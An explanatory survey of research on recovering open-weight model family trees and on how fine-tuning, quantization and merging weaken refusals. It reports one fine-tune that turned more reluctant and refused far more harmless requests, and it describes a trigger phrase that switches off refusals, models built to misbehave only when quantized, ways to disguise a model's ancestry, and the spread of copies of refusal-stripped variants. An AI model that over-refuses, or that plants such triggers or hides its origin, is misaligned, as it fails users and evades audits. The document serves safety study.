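Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, checked more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face. About 36% had no model card. The researchers used a language model to read the remaining cards and found that about 35% contained nothing useful about the model's origins, so roughly 60% of all the models had no usable record of their ancestry. Many of the other cards named only the base model at the top of the family and left out the immediate parent. The researchers read a sample of 500 cards themselves and estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the parent, which would be about a fifth of all models.

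Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, which fits the 36% without one. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues report a much higher share with no card at all, over 60%, possibly because they combined missing cards with uninformative ones. They also found that fewer than 30% of models name a parent. Even a correct record can lose its value if someone deletes the parent. Of 33,870 models named as the source of others, 1,612 were no longer on the hub. The loss of one of them, a copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, broke 3,038 references.

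### Reading a family tree from the weights

People enforcing a licence or tracing a fault may need to know which model another was derived from, even when no one recorded it. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a model's weights contain evidence of its ancestry. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen designed a four-step algorithm called MoTHer that uses this evidence to reconstruct a whole model family.

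1. Measure distances. For every pair of models, the program calculates how far apart the weights are in each layer and averages the results. In a test family of 21 models, this distance correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with the number of steps between two models in the tree. For adapters, the program instead measures how complicated the difference between two models is, using the rank of the difference matrix.
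2. Separate the families. The program groups models whose weights are close together. It cannot rely on architecture for this, because developers often train unrelated base models to the same design.
3. Look for the direction of descent. Distance is the same both ways, so it cannot distinguish parent from child. The program uses kurtosis, a number that is high when a few weights lie very far from the rest. Kurtosis generally rises while a model learns from broad data and falls while it specialises, so among fine-tunes the model with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent.
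4. Find the best-fitting tree. Each possible arrow from one model to another gets a cost, which is the distance between them plus a penalty if the arrow contradicts the kurtosis. The program then chooses one parent for every model except the root, with no loops, so that the total cost is as low as possible.

A small example has three models, A, B and C. The distance is 2 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 3 between A and C. A has the highest kurtosis and C the lowest. Each arrow from lower to higher kurtosis adds a penalty of 0.3 times the average distance, or 0.7. The chain A → B → C has a total of 2 + 2 = 4. Making B the parent of both others gives 4.7, because the arrow from B to A adds the penalty. Making A the parent of both gives 2 + 3 = 5, and the reversed chain gives 5.4. The program picks A → B → C because its total is the lowest.

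Step 4 covers the whole family at once because choosing the best parent for each model separately could produce a loop, such as A descending from B and B from A. The penalty is small enough that strong evidence from the distances can override a misleading kurtosis.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen tested the algorithm on four groups of 105 image classifiers that they had fine-tuned themselves. It recovered between 83% and 100% of the links, and did worst on the group that mixed full fine-tunes with adapters. Setting 90% of the weights to zero lowered its accuracy by only 4 percentage points, and quantizing half of the models lowered it by less than one. On five published versions of Stable Diffusion, it got three of the four links right, but the researchers had to reverse the direction it inferred from kurtosis because those versions had received further broad training. Someone who does not know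 what kind of training a model has had might therefore mistake the parent for the child.

### Why real families are harder

MoTHer did much worse when Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues ran it on three model families from Hugging Face. The table gives the share of links recovered by MoTHer, by simply guessing that every model has the same prolific parent, and by a new method the team built for Hugging Face.

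| Family | Same parent for every model | MoTHer | Method built for the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15% | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25% | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 37% | 51% | 85% |

Several common uploading habits make ancestry hard to recover. People often re-upload a popular model unchanged, and the copy is exactly as far from every other model as the original is. A quantization is nearly as hard to tell from its parent. Some people train dozens of versions from one parent with slightly different settings, and these siblings can be closer to each other than to the parent. Others upload a series of snapshots from a single training run, which should form a chain. Merges do not fit into a tree.

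The new method has a rule for each of these habits. It never treats a quantization or a spare copy as a parent. It assumes that parents were uploaded before their children, as they were in 99.73% of documented pairs. To distinguish successive snapshots from siblings, it checks whether models with similar weights also have similar dates. If they do, it takes a model's nearest neighbour as its parent, and otherwise the oldest of its near neighbours. For merges, it uses any parents named in the model card. The rule for quantizations mattered most in the Llama family, where dropping it cut accuracy from 80% to 37%.

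The researchers derived and tested these rules using documented families, and people who don't document their models may have different habits. Upload dates can also be misleading if someone deletes and re-uploads an old model, or if the original was first published on another site.

### Telling parent from child with a third model

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, found a better way to tell which of two models is the parent. Their method compares both models with a third from the same family, called a witness. Suppose the parent is at (0, 0), its child is at (1, 0), and the witness, a second child, is at (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at a right angle. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the witness are only 45 degrees apart, because both involve undoing the first child's own training. For each model in the pair, the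 program therefore calculates how closely the direction to the other model matches the direction to the witness, and it picks the model with the weaker match as the parent.

The measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle, which is 0 for a right angle and 1 for identical directions. In the example it is 0 from the parent and about 0.71 from the child. In general, the method gives the right answer when

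ρ < λ/2

where ρ is the cosine between the two children's updates as seen from the parent, and λ is the length of the tested child's update divided by the length of the witness's. It can therefore fail if the two updates point in similar directions, or if the tested child has changed much less than the witness.

Li and colleagues tried the method on 176 language models from 16 families. With one witness, it identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions, compared with 74.4% for kurtosis and 76.9% for a rule based on the overall size of the weights. Averaging over all available witnesses raised the figure to 99.4%. A variant that compares only the main directions of each update also found the base model in all 16 families, while MoTHer found it in three. The researchers took the correct answers from the uploaders' declarations, so any undetected errors in those would make the measured accuracy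 too low or too high.

If two children's updates are equally long, the condition becomes ρ < 1/2. In the model with a shared shift and independent noise, the cosine between two siblings' updates is about s²/(s² + v), which is below one half exactly when s² is less than v. The method therefore works when siblings are further from each other than from their parent, the reverse of the close siblings that Laufer and colleagues found in metadata. Li and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.023 between siblings' updates from the parent, so the updates share almost no common direction. When Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen fine-tuned one image model three times with identical settings but different random seeds, all three siblings were further from each other than from the parent.

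Fine-tunes of the same model tend to get similar descriptions, but their weights move in largely separate directions. Training calculates these changes rather than making them at random, but people train for many purposes, and a model with billions of weights can change in many directions.

### Ancestry without access to the weights

If a company offers a derivative only through an API, outsiders cannot compare its weights with those of other models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* describes a method that requires only the probabilities a model assigns to given texts. Fine-tuning a model on a set of examples makes it assign them higher probability, and models later derived from it largely retain the increase.

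Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on arithmetic, then further trains a copy of the result on translation. This child outperforms its true parent only on translation, but outperforms the base on both tasks. It does worse than its own descendants on whatever they learned later. The method therefore scores each candidate parent by taking the child's largest improvement over it and subtracting the larger of the second-largest improvement and the largest decline. If the child's gains are 0.5 on translation and 0.4 on arithmetic, the base scores 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, while the true parent scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. A program then finds the tree with the highest total score.

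In 25 test families of seven or nine language models, the method found the right parent for 74% of models using the actual training examples and 56% using similar examples that had not been part of the training. A tree based only on the similarity of the models' outputs got 62% and 51%, respectively, and a random guess in a family of seven would be right about 17% of the time. The method did worse with the similar examples because the increases that came from a model's ancestors had the right sign in only 46% of cases, compared with 92% for the training examples. An outside investigator will usually lack the training examples, so 56% is the more realistic figure.

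The method also requires a list of all the tasks used for training and a complete set of the models in the family. Neither is likely to be available on a public hub. When the researchers compared weights instead, they recovered every link in their test families, but not which model in each linked pair was derived from the other. A family with published weights is therefore much easier to reconstruct than one behind an API.

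### Merges, missing ancestors and disguise

Merges require a different calculation. Li and colleagues' method correctly placed a merge of two siblings below their shared base in 96% to 97% of decisions with one witness, but it does not identify the siblings. Most merging programs add the parents' weights in fixed proportions, which *modelDNA* (2026) works out from the merged weights. In the earlier example of a model with two weights, the base was (1.0, 2.0) and the parents were (1.4, 2.0) and (1.0, 1.5). In a merge with weights (1.2, 1.75), the first weight has moved halfway from the base to parent 1 and the second has moved halfway to parent 2, so each parent's proportion was 0.5.

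Real models have billions of weights but only a few unknown proportions, so *modelDNA* samples about 500,000 weights from a model with 7 billion and finds the proportions that fit them best. Some merging methods drop part of each parent's changes at random, which makes the fit less exact but does not bias the estimated proportions. But the calculation can only find parents that are among the candidates. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen also identified both parents of every merge in a small test, though they chose from only three candidates, all unrelated to each other.

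A missing ancestor causes a similar problem. Tree-building programs assign every model except the root a parent from among the models they are given. If a company fine-tunes a model twice and publishes only the second version, the program will attach that version to its grandparent or some other relative, and the resulting tree may look plausible.

Measuring how closely two models are related can reveal such a gap. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, trained a network to judge whether the difference between two models' weights accounts for the difference in their answers, as it should if one descends from the other. In families of image classifiers, the similarity score was typically between 0.83 and 0.88 for a parent and child, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent, and 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent.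 Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.20. A score of 0.55 between a supposed parent and child would therefore suggest that a generation is missing, although the ranges vary between architectures. On language models from Hugging Face, the test recognised 97% of true pairs in a Llama family and 99% in a Qwen family, with false alarms in 2% and 1% of unrelated pairs.

Ancestry is harder to recover when someone wants to hide a model's origin. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) lists fine-tuning, pruning (removing weights), quantization and rearranging the weights as ordinary edits that can obscure the relationship while leaving the model's main abilities intact. Rearranging takes the least work. As in the earlier example of two swapped units, the model's outputs stay exactly the same, so tests that use only outputs are unaffected, but a program that compares weights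 position by position may classify the two models as unrelated.

Distillation hides a model's origin more thoroughly. Someone trains a new model to imitate an old one's answers, so the new model inherits behaviour but no weights. Shang and colleagues tried to detect this by distilling the suspect model back into the original architecture before testing it. The original classifier was about 90% accurate. The test detected the relationship 76% of the time when the imitation was 65% accurate, but only 36% of the time when it was 49% accurate. Heavy pruning also weakened detection, particularly for language models and image generators, but removing half of the weights badly damaged the models too. In these tests, a person could hide a model's origin more completely by accepting a worse model. Li and colleagues did not test their method against deliberate tampering.

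Some tests rely on a trait that derivatives usually keep. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the pattern of internal activity in a model when it responds to harmful requests. This pattern stays recognisable after ordinary fine-tuning, quantization and merging, and differs between independently trained families. But changes that break the model's safety training can disrupt the pattern, so the test is least dependable for derivatives whose refusals someone has deliberately removed.

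## How safety behaviour is lost by accident, and which hidden traits are inherited

Fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose can accidentally weaken its refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's API, GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of replies with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Another dataset, Dolly, raised it to 12.1% and 23.9% respectively.

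Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning succeeded more often than others. But Qi and colleagues made these fine-tunes themselves, from models now long out of date. More recent studies have tested derivatives that other people published.

### Public fine-tunes in two families

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited small public models from the Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B families. They began in January 2026 with 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four popular base models on Hugging Face. They used keyword searches and a language model to find derivatives whose model cards documented their training, then chose a varied sample of nine Llama models and five Qwen models by hand. One model in each group was the reference, the developer's own "instruct" model, already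 trained for chat and refusal. The method favours well-documented models, so the results don't give a rate for all of Hugging Face.

Each model answered prompts from 15 public benchmarks, and three AI judges labelled each reply by majority vote. Each model received four scores out of 100, for resisting harmful requests (safety), resisting requests for help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general ability. On safety, the Llama derivatives averaged 50.9, which was 4.9 points below their instruct model's 55.8. The Qwen derivatives averaged 0.7 points above their instruct model.

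These averages include three models that are not evidence about accidental loss of safety behaviour. One is a Llama model whose refusals were deliberately removed, another is a Qwen model trained on harmful answers, and the third is Meta's pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, from which Meta made the instruct model. The table shows the other nine models, all ordinary fine-tunes, with their changes in points from the instruct model. A minus sign means a worse score.

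| Fine-tune | Purpose | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama family* | | | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software tools | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
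| APIGen-FC | Calling software tools | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step reasoning | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| *Qwen family* | | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| DynaGuard | Checking content | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software tools | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

The six Llama fine-tunes lost 3.3 points of safety on average, and the three Qwen fine-tunes gained 1.8. Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained the most, but it also accepted far fewer harmless requests, so it had become more reluctant in general.

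Much of the Llama loss comes from Aegis-SFT-DPO, even though its maker trained it on a content-safety dataset. It may never have inherited Meta's refusals. In the layer that Han and Takahashi checked, its weights differ from the instruct model's by 18.3%, the same figure as for code-instruct and Meta's pretrained model. The other four models differ by 0.9% to 3.8%. The makers of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct therefore probably started from the pretrained model, which had no refusal training. Without these two models, the average loss in the Llama family is only 0.6 points.

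The results for the two deliberately unsafe models cast doubt on the test. The one without refusals scored only 1.9 points below its instruct model on safety, and the one with harmful training only 2.7 points below. A test that barely detects the deliberate removal of safety behaviour is weak evidence about small accidental losses. The gaps may be small because every model received the same instruction to refuse unsafe requests. The judges were also inconsistent, with all three agreeing on just 22.4% of replies. Sushi-Coder's loss of 13.5 points is harder to dismiss because it is much larger.

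Han and Takahashi also propose a repair. They compare the instruct model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts and treat the average difference as a safety direction. A small adapter then amplifies the part of each layer's output that lies along this direction, by a fifth in the small models. The adapter is calculated without further training, and the same one is used for a whole family.

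The adapter raised the Llama derivatives' average safety score to 59.3, above the instruct model's 55.8. Averaged over all four scores, it recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost in the Llama family and 2.8 of 7.7 in the Qwen family. Among the nine ordinary fine-tunes, five improved by at least 4 points overall, three got worse by 1 to 2 points, and Sushi-Coder barely changed. The safety gain in the small models depended on the majority vote, since some judges' ratings alone would have shown a loss.

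Fine-tuning a model for a specialty such as medicine often weakens its safety, but not always. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the pair with 8 billion weights and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the pair with 32 billion. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety fell in three lines of medical models and improved in a fourth. In a fifth, the effect depended on the model's size.

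### Quantization can weaken refusals or strengthen them

Quantizing a model can weaken its refusals without making its writing worse. People who quantize a model may miss this, because they usually check that it still writes well and may assume that it still refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that rely on sample texts. The GGUF formats, which are common on personal computers, preserved refusals much better. At 4 bits or more, none changed the judged refusal rate by more than 2.8 points.

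Quantization can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) gave small models 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. At 4 bits, refusals rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The average refusal rate across all the models hid both changes, rising only from 18.6% to 19.1%. No model changed significantly at 8 bits.

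*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) investigated why the direction varies. At full precision, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past refusals. At 4 bits it complied with 34.8%. But it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B moved the other way. Once a reply had begun to comply, the 4-bit copy continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. A third model showed no significant change.

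Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with artificial errors of the same size. Across six versions of each model with shuffled or random errors, refusals barely changed on average. Reversing the sign of every real error appeared to reverse the effect, and halving the errors still made Llama 5.8 points less compliant. The change in refusals therefore depends on the specific pattern of rounding errors, so two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. A common 4-bit GGUF format did not shift refusals in Llama or Qwen. Because quantized models are rarely used to make new models, these changes affect people who run the copies much more than later models.

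### Merging usually keeps refusals that the parents share

A merged model should refuse harmful requests if its base model does and the fine-tunes being merged have left that safety training mostly intact. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) confirmed this for Llama-2 models at two sizes. On average, the ten pairwise merges of five fine-tunes complied with 0% of a standard set of direct harmful requests.

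When an instruct model is merged with its own pretrained version, only one parent has had refusal training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested such merges with Gemma and Qwen models. As the share of pretrained weights grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the pretrained model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, so the merge weakened the model's restraint without adding dangerous knowledge.

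Training a model in one safety behaviour can also weaken another. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes two fine-tunes of a Gemma model with a billion weights. The first learned to grade how harmful a medical request is, and it graded 77.0% of requests correctly. But because it had learned to answer with a grade, its refusal rate on jailbreak prompts fell from 28.7% to 0.8%. The second learned to refuse, and it refused 88.0% of the jailbreak prompts.

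Merging the two in equal parts, by four methods, gave models that refused 81% to 85% of the jailbreak prompts. None graded more than 12.9% of requests correctly, about half the rate expected from random guessing among the four grades. The refusal training had changed each layer four to five times as much as the grading training, so it dominated the merge. Merging can also weaken refusal. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing parent on less data, it refused 77.0% of jailbreak prompts, but one of its merges refused only 29.2%.

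Merging two models that each pass safety tests can produce an unsafe one. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), such merges gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time. The researchers had prepared the parent models for this purpose, so the figure does not describe ordinary merges, but someone who downloaded and merged the parents would not know they had been prepared. Song and Zheng warn that other merges can also develop unsafe behaviour absent from both parents, and that nobody can test a merged model on every possible input.

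### Why refusals are fragile

General abilities often survive changes that weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues' fine-tuned models still handled ordinary tasks well, and many of Kadadekar's quantized models kept their text quality. But Han and Takahashi's ordinary fine-tunes scored about 10 points lower on a test of general ability in both model families. The Llama instruct model scored only 16.9 out of 100 on that test before fine-tuning, and the researchers call the test a weak measure of side effects in the small models.

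The simplest explanation is forgetting. Almost any training text exercises a model's grammar and general knowledge, so training corrects the weights if either gets worse. A dataset with no harmful requests provides no such correction for refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause, and a conflict between training for helpfulness and training for refusal as another. If forgetting is the cause, adding refusals to the new data should help. Mixing 250 safety examples into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of worst-rated replies from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends adding a few dozen of the base model's own refusals, five copies of each, and then checking whether the fine-tuned model refuses too many harmless requests.

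Another explanation is that refusal training mainly affects how a reply begins, according to research that Kaya summarises. If the model opens by agreeing to help, it tends to go on to comply. Fine-tuning on thousands of eager answers could therefore undo refusals just by changing how replies start. Kaya's results for Qwen2.5-3B fit this explanation, since the full-precision model almost never complied with the same requests when it chose its own opening.

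Other researchers have traced refusals to a single direction in a model's internal activity. That direction often changes little even when refusals are lost. In Kadadekar's quantized models, its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97, even where refusals had collapsed. The similarity was also 0.97 in Sushi-Coder. Across twelve small derivatives, Han and Takahashi found only a weak correlation (−0.23) between this similarity and the overall decline in scores.

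Kaya also describes work on a "safety basin", a region around the original weights within which random changes leave a model's average safety intact. The artificial rounding errors are consistent with this, since they made little difference on average. But the changes made in fine-tuning are calculated, and a calculated change can affect one ability far more than a random change of the same size, as Ilharco and colleagues found with image classifiers. A fine-tune could therefore leave the basin after changing the weights only slightly.

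Several of these accounts may be right at once, but none yet predicts which derivatives will lose their refusals, so the only dependable method is to test each derivative against its parent. *Lost in Refusal* adds that the tests should cover every language the model will be used in, including languages absent from the new training data.

### Hidden triggers

Even careful testing can miss behaviour that appears only under special conditions. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo so that an unusual phrase switched off its refusals. Without the phrase, the altered model gave the worst-rated replies to 4.2% of their 330 harmful requests, not much more than the original's 1.8%. Adding the phrase to the same requests raised the figure to 63.3%.

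Anyone who copies such a model unchanged also copies the trigger. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass between many people, any of whom could introduce harmful behaviour.

It is less certain that a trigger would survive further fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues measured the 63.3% in the model where they planted the phrase, not in later derivatives of it. A new dataset is unlikely to contain the phrase, so training would not directly correct the response to it. But refusals weaken even when a dataset contains no harmful requests, so a trigger could weaken too. How long it lasts probably depends on the new data and on how far training moves the weights.

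Quantization can also expose a hidden trait. Kaya cites studies in which researchers built models that behaved well at full precision but badly once quantized. As with the prepared parents of an unsafe merge, testing the full-precision model on the hub would not reveal the problem, because the bad behaviour appears only in the derivative.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

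1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers take a fresh copy of the same model, the student, and fine-tune it on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never receives the instruction about the animal.
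4. They ask the student, in many different wordings, for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. In Nief and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under the model's standard instructions. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in Qwen, but not when the teacher and student had different base models.

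A small example shows why a shared base could matter. Suppose a model has two weights, both 1.0. Its preference for owls depends only on the first, while the numbers it writes depend on the sum of the two. Training a teacher to prefer owls raises its first weight to 1.4, which also raises the sum from 2.0 to 2.4. A student with the original weights is then trained to write the teacher's numbers, so its sum has to rise by 0.4. Training splits this increase equally, bringing both weights to 1.2. The student has acquired half of the teacher's change, although its data never mentioned owls. In a model with a different base, the weights that affect numbers may not affect the preference for owls.

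The example simplifies the experiment, in which an instruction gave the teacher its preference without changing its weights. The example also suggests why the effect might be weak. If a hundred weights shared the correction equally, the one for owls would rise by only 0.004.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student learns. With adapters, the wolf figure was 20.8% at rank 8, peaked at 50.4% at rank 32, and fell to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Different animals peaked at different ranks, and a preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect also largely depended on using the same standing instructions in training and testing. At rank 32, leaving them out of the test cut the wolf figure from 50.4% to 12.9%. They observed subliminal learning in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1, and they regard it as an unreliable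 way to pass on a trait.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and confirmed the basic result, with somewhat larger effects than the original for eagles, pandas and phoenixes. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the effect is stronger with regularization, a set of techniques that limit how closely a model fits its training data.

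Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences, and accidental transfer is less likely because it depends on matching instructions. But people routinely fine-tune with adapters, and they do train models on the output of related ones. When a trait passes this way, the student gets its weights from the base model and the trait from the teacher, a related model that is not its ancestor. A family tree reconstructed from weights would probably show the student as a child of the base, with no link to the teacher.

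## Safety-removed variants and why their copies persist

Some people deliberately modify a model so that it answers requests the original would refuse, then publish the result. These safety-removed variants are usually labelled "uncensored". A hub can delete a variant, but by then other people may have published copies. Whether the variant stays available depends on how many copies exist, who holds them, and how many a single decision could remove.

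### How many variants there are

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, has the most detailed count of safety-removed variants. It covers uploads to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The firm searched for 55 terms that suggest removed safeguards, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results and reject 30% as false matches. This left 12,360 repositories, each a single upload with its own page.

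| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Originals, whose makers removed the refusals themselves | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of existing variants | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets for training models without safeguards | 178 |

The compressed copies are mostly quantizations in formats that run on home computers, and there are about 2.4 of them for every original. The number of repositories can differ from the number of distinct sets of weights, because two people who quantize the same variant with the same settings may upload identical files, and a single repository can hold several versions at different levels of compression. The number of originals is a better guide to how often someone has removed a model's refusals.

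10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. If one in ten of the accepted repositories were misclassified, the total would fall by more than 1,200. The total could also be too low, because a keyword search misses variants whose makers do not advertise them.

Other counts use different definitions. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj searched names, tags and model cards for similar keywords. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues started from about 1,200 known examples and followed recorded links between models and training datasets to find more. They tested a random sample of 84, and all lacked safeguards. But their definition includes base models that never had refusal training, one of which had nearly 20 million downloads. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), Stokel-Walker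 gives a figure for models with any of three tags that indicate removed safeguards.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories found by keyword | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Search results sorted by GPT-5 | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three tags | More than 6,500 |

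The figure for July 2026 is probably lower because it uses a narrower definition, not because there were fewer models. Counts of a single label show rapid growth. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with the most common label in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

The 8,608 repositories of safety-removed variants that Sokhansanj identified made up less than half a percent of the models on Hugging Face at the time. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million of a single popular Qwen model. Download counts overstate the number of users, because people often download a model again to run it on a new machine.

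### Whether the variants comply

Most variants answer harmful requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 variants and five ordinary models. On average, the variants complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the ordinary models with 19.2%. For requests such as writing a phishing script, compliance was almost zero among the ordinary models and more than 75% among the variants. Larger variants were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones. The five ordinary models were not the parents of all 20 variants, so the comparison does not measure how much each variant had changed.

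Lin and colleagues compared some variants with their parent models, counting a reply as compliant if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases. Variants compressed by quantization complied with 68.1% of harmful requests, compared with 71.9% for their parents, so quantization left compliance almost unchanged. Merges that included at least one variant complied with 65.8%, compared with 62.5% for their parents. Someone who compresses or merges a variant can therefore pass on its lack of safeguards without having to remove them again.

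### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs divides the people involved into producers, who remove the refusals, and redistributors, who repackage existing variants and upload them again. It found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of the producers also redistributed.

Production of safety-removed variants is spread widely, but redistribution is much more concentrated. Of the producers, 61% published just one variant, and the 22 busiest made 31% of the originals. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest alone published 36%. The largest account takes requests from the public, with about 3,000 discussions so far, and automates part of the work. Another of the three converts models of every kind, and variants are a small part of its collection of more than 26,000 models.

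10a Labs saw no sign that redistributors coordinate with producers. Redistributors don't need to, because anyone can download a published variant and compress it. Commercial variants spread the same way. After one company commissioned a variant from a well-known producer, other accounts uploaded 73 repackaged copies of it.

The search method may exaggerate the concentration, because 10a Labs collected everything from 15 prolific accounts but only keyword matches from the rest. But Sokhansanj relied on keywords alone and found a similar pattern. Twenty of the 1,303 accounts in that survey hosted 54% of the repositories and served 85.8% of the downloads, and five accounts served 60.6%.

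Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required some knowledge of its internal workings. Then a new program automated the process. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the program and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. People who used the program were more likely to make a second variant. About 49% stopped after one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

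The program may not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, or about 183 of the 338 a month. The other 155 a month were well above the earlier total of 89. Either other methods had become more popular too, or some producers used the program without mentioning it. For 21% of all the originals, the metadata don't indicate the method.

Producers' choice of base models has shifted with the general popularity of open-weight models. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of these Chinese models are from Alibaba's Qwen family. Producers also favour small models. About 41% of the repositories contain models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which can run on a good laptop.

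### How copies keep a variant available

Suppose that a variant has n copies in all, and that hubs remove each copy with probability r, whatever happens to the others. They remove every copy with probability rⁿ, so

chance that at least one copy survives = 1 − rⁿ

If a removal effort catches nine copies out of ten (r = 0.9), a variant with no copies besides the original survives with probability 0.10. The average variant in 10a Labs' data has 3.4 copies, counting the original and 2.4 compressed copies, so its chance of survival is 1 − 0.9^3.4, or about 0.30. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of one popular producer's 192 originals, or about 9.4 each. With 10.4 copies in all, the chance of survival is about 0.67. It passes 0.95 at 29 copies.

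A variant with the average number of copies has a 0.30 chance of survival, but the average chance across all variants is lower, because copies are unevenly distributed and the extra ones mostly protect variants that are already popular. Suppose one variant in ten has 25 copies and the other nine have one each. The average is still 3.4 copies, but the much-copied variant survives with probability 0.93 and each of the others with probability 0.10, so the average chance of survival is only 0.18.

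The formula also assumes that hubs decide on each copy separately, which is false when a hub bans a variant and applies the ban to every copy. Redistributors often keep the original's name in the copy's name, so the hub could find many of the copies with one search. In the extreme case, the hub removes all the copies or none. If it removes them all with probability 0.9, the variant survives with probability 0.10, whether it has three copies or three hundred. Spreading the copies over two hubs that each make their own all-or-nothing decision raises the chance of survival to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Additional copies therefore help most on hubs that decide separately.

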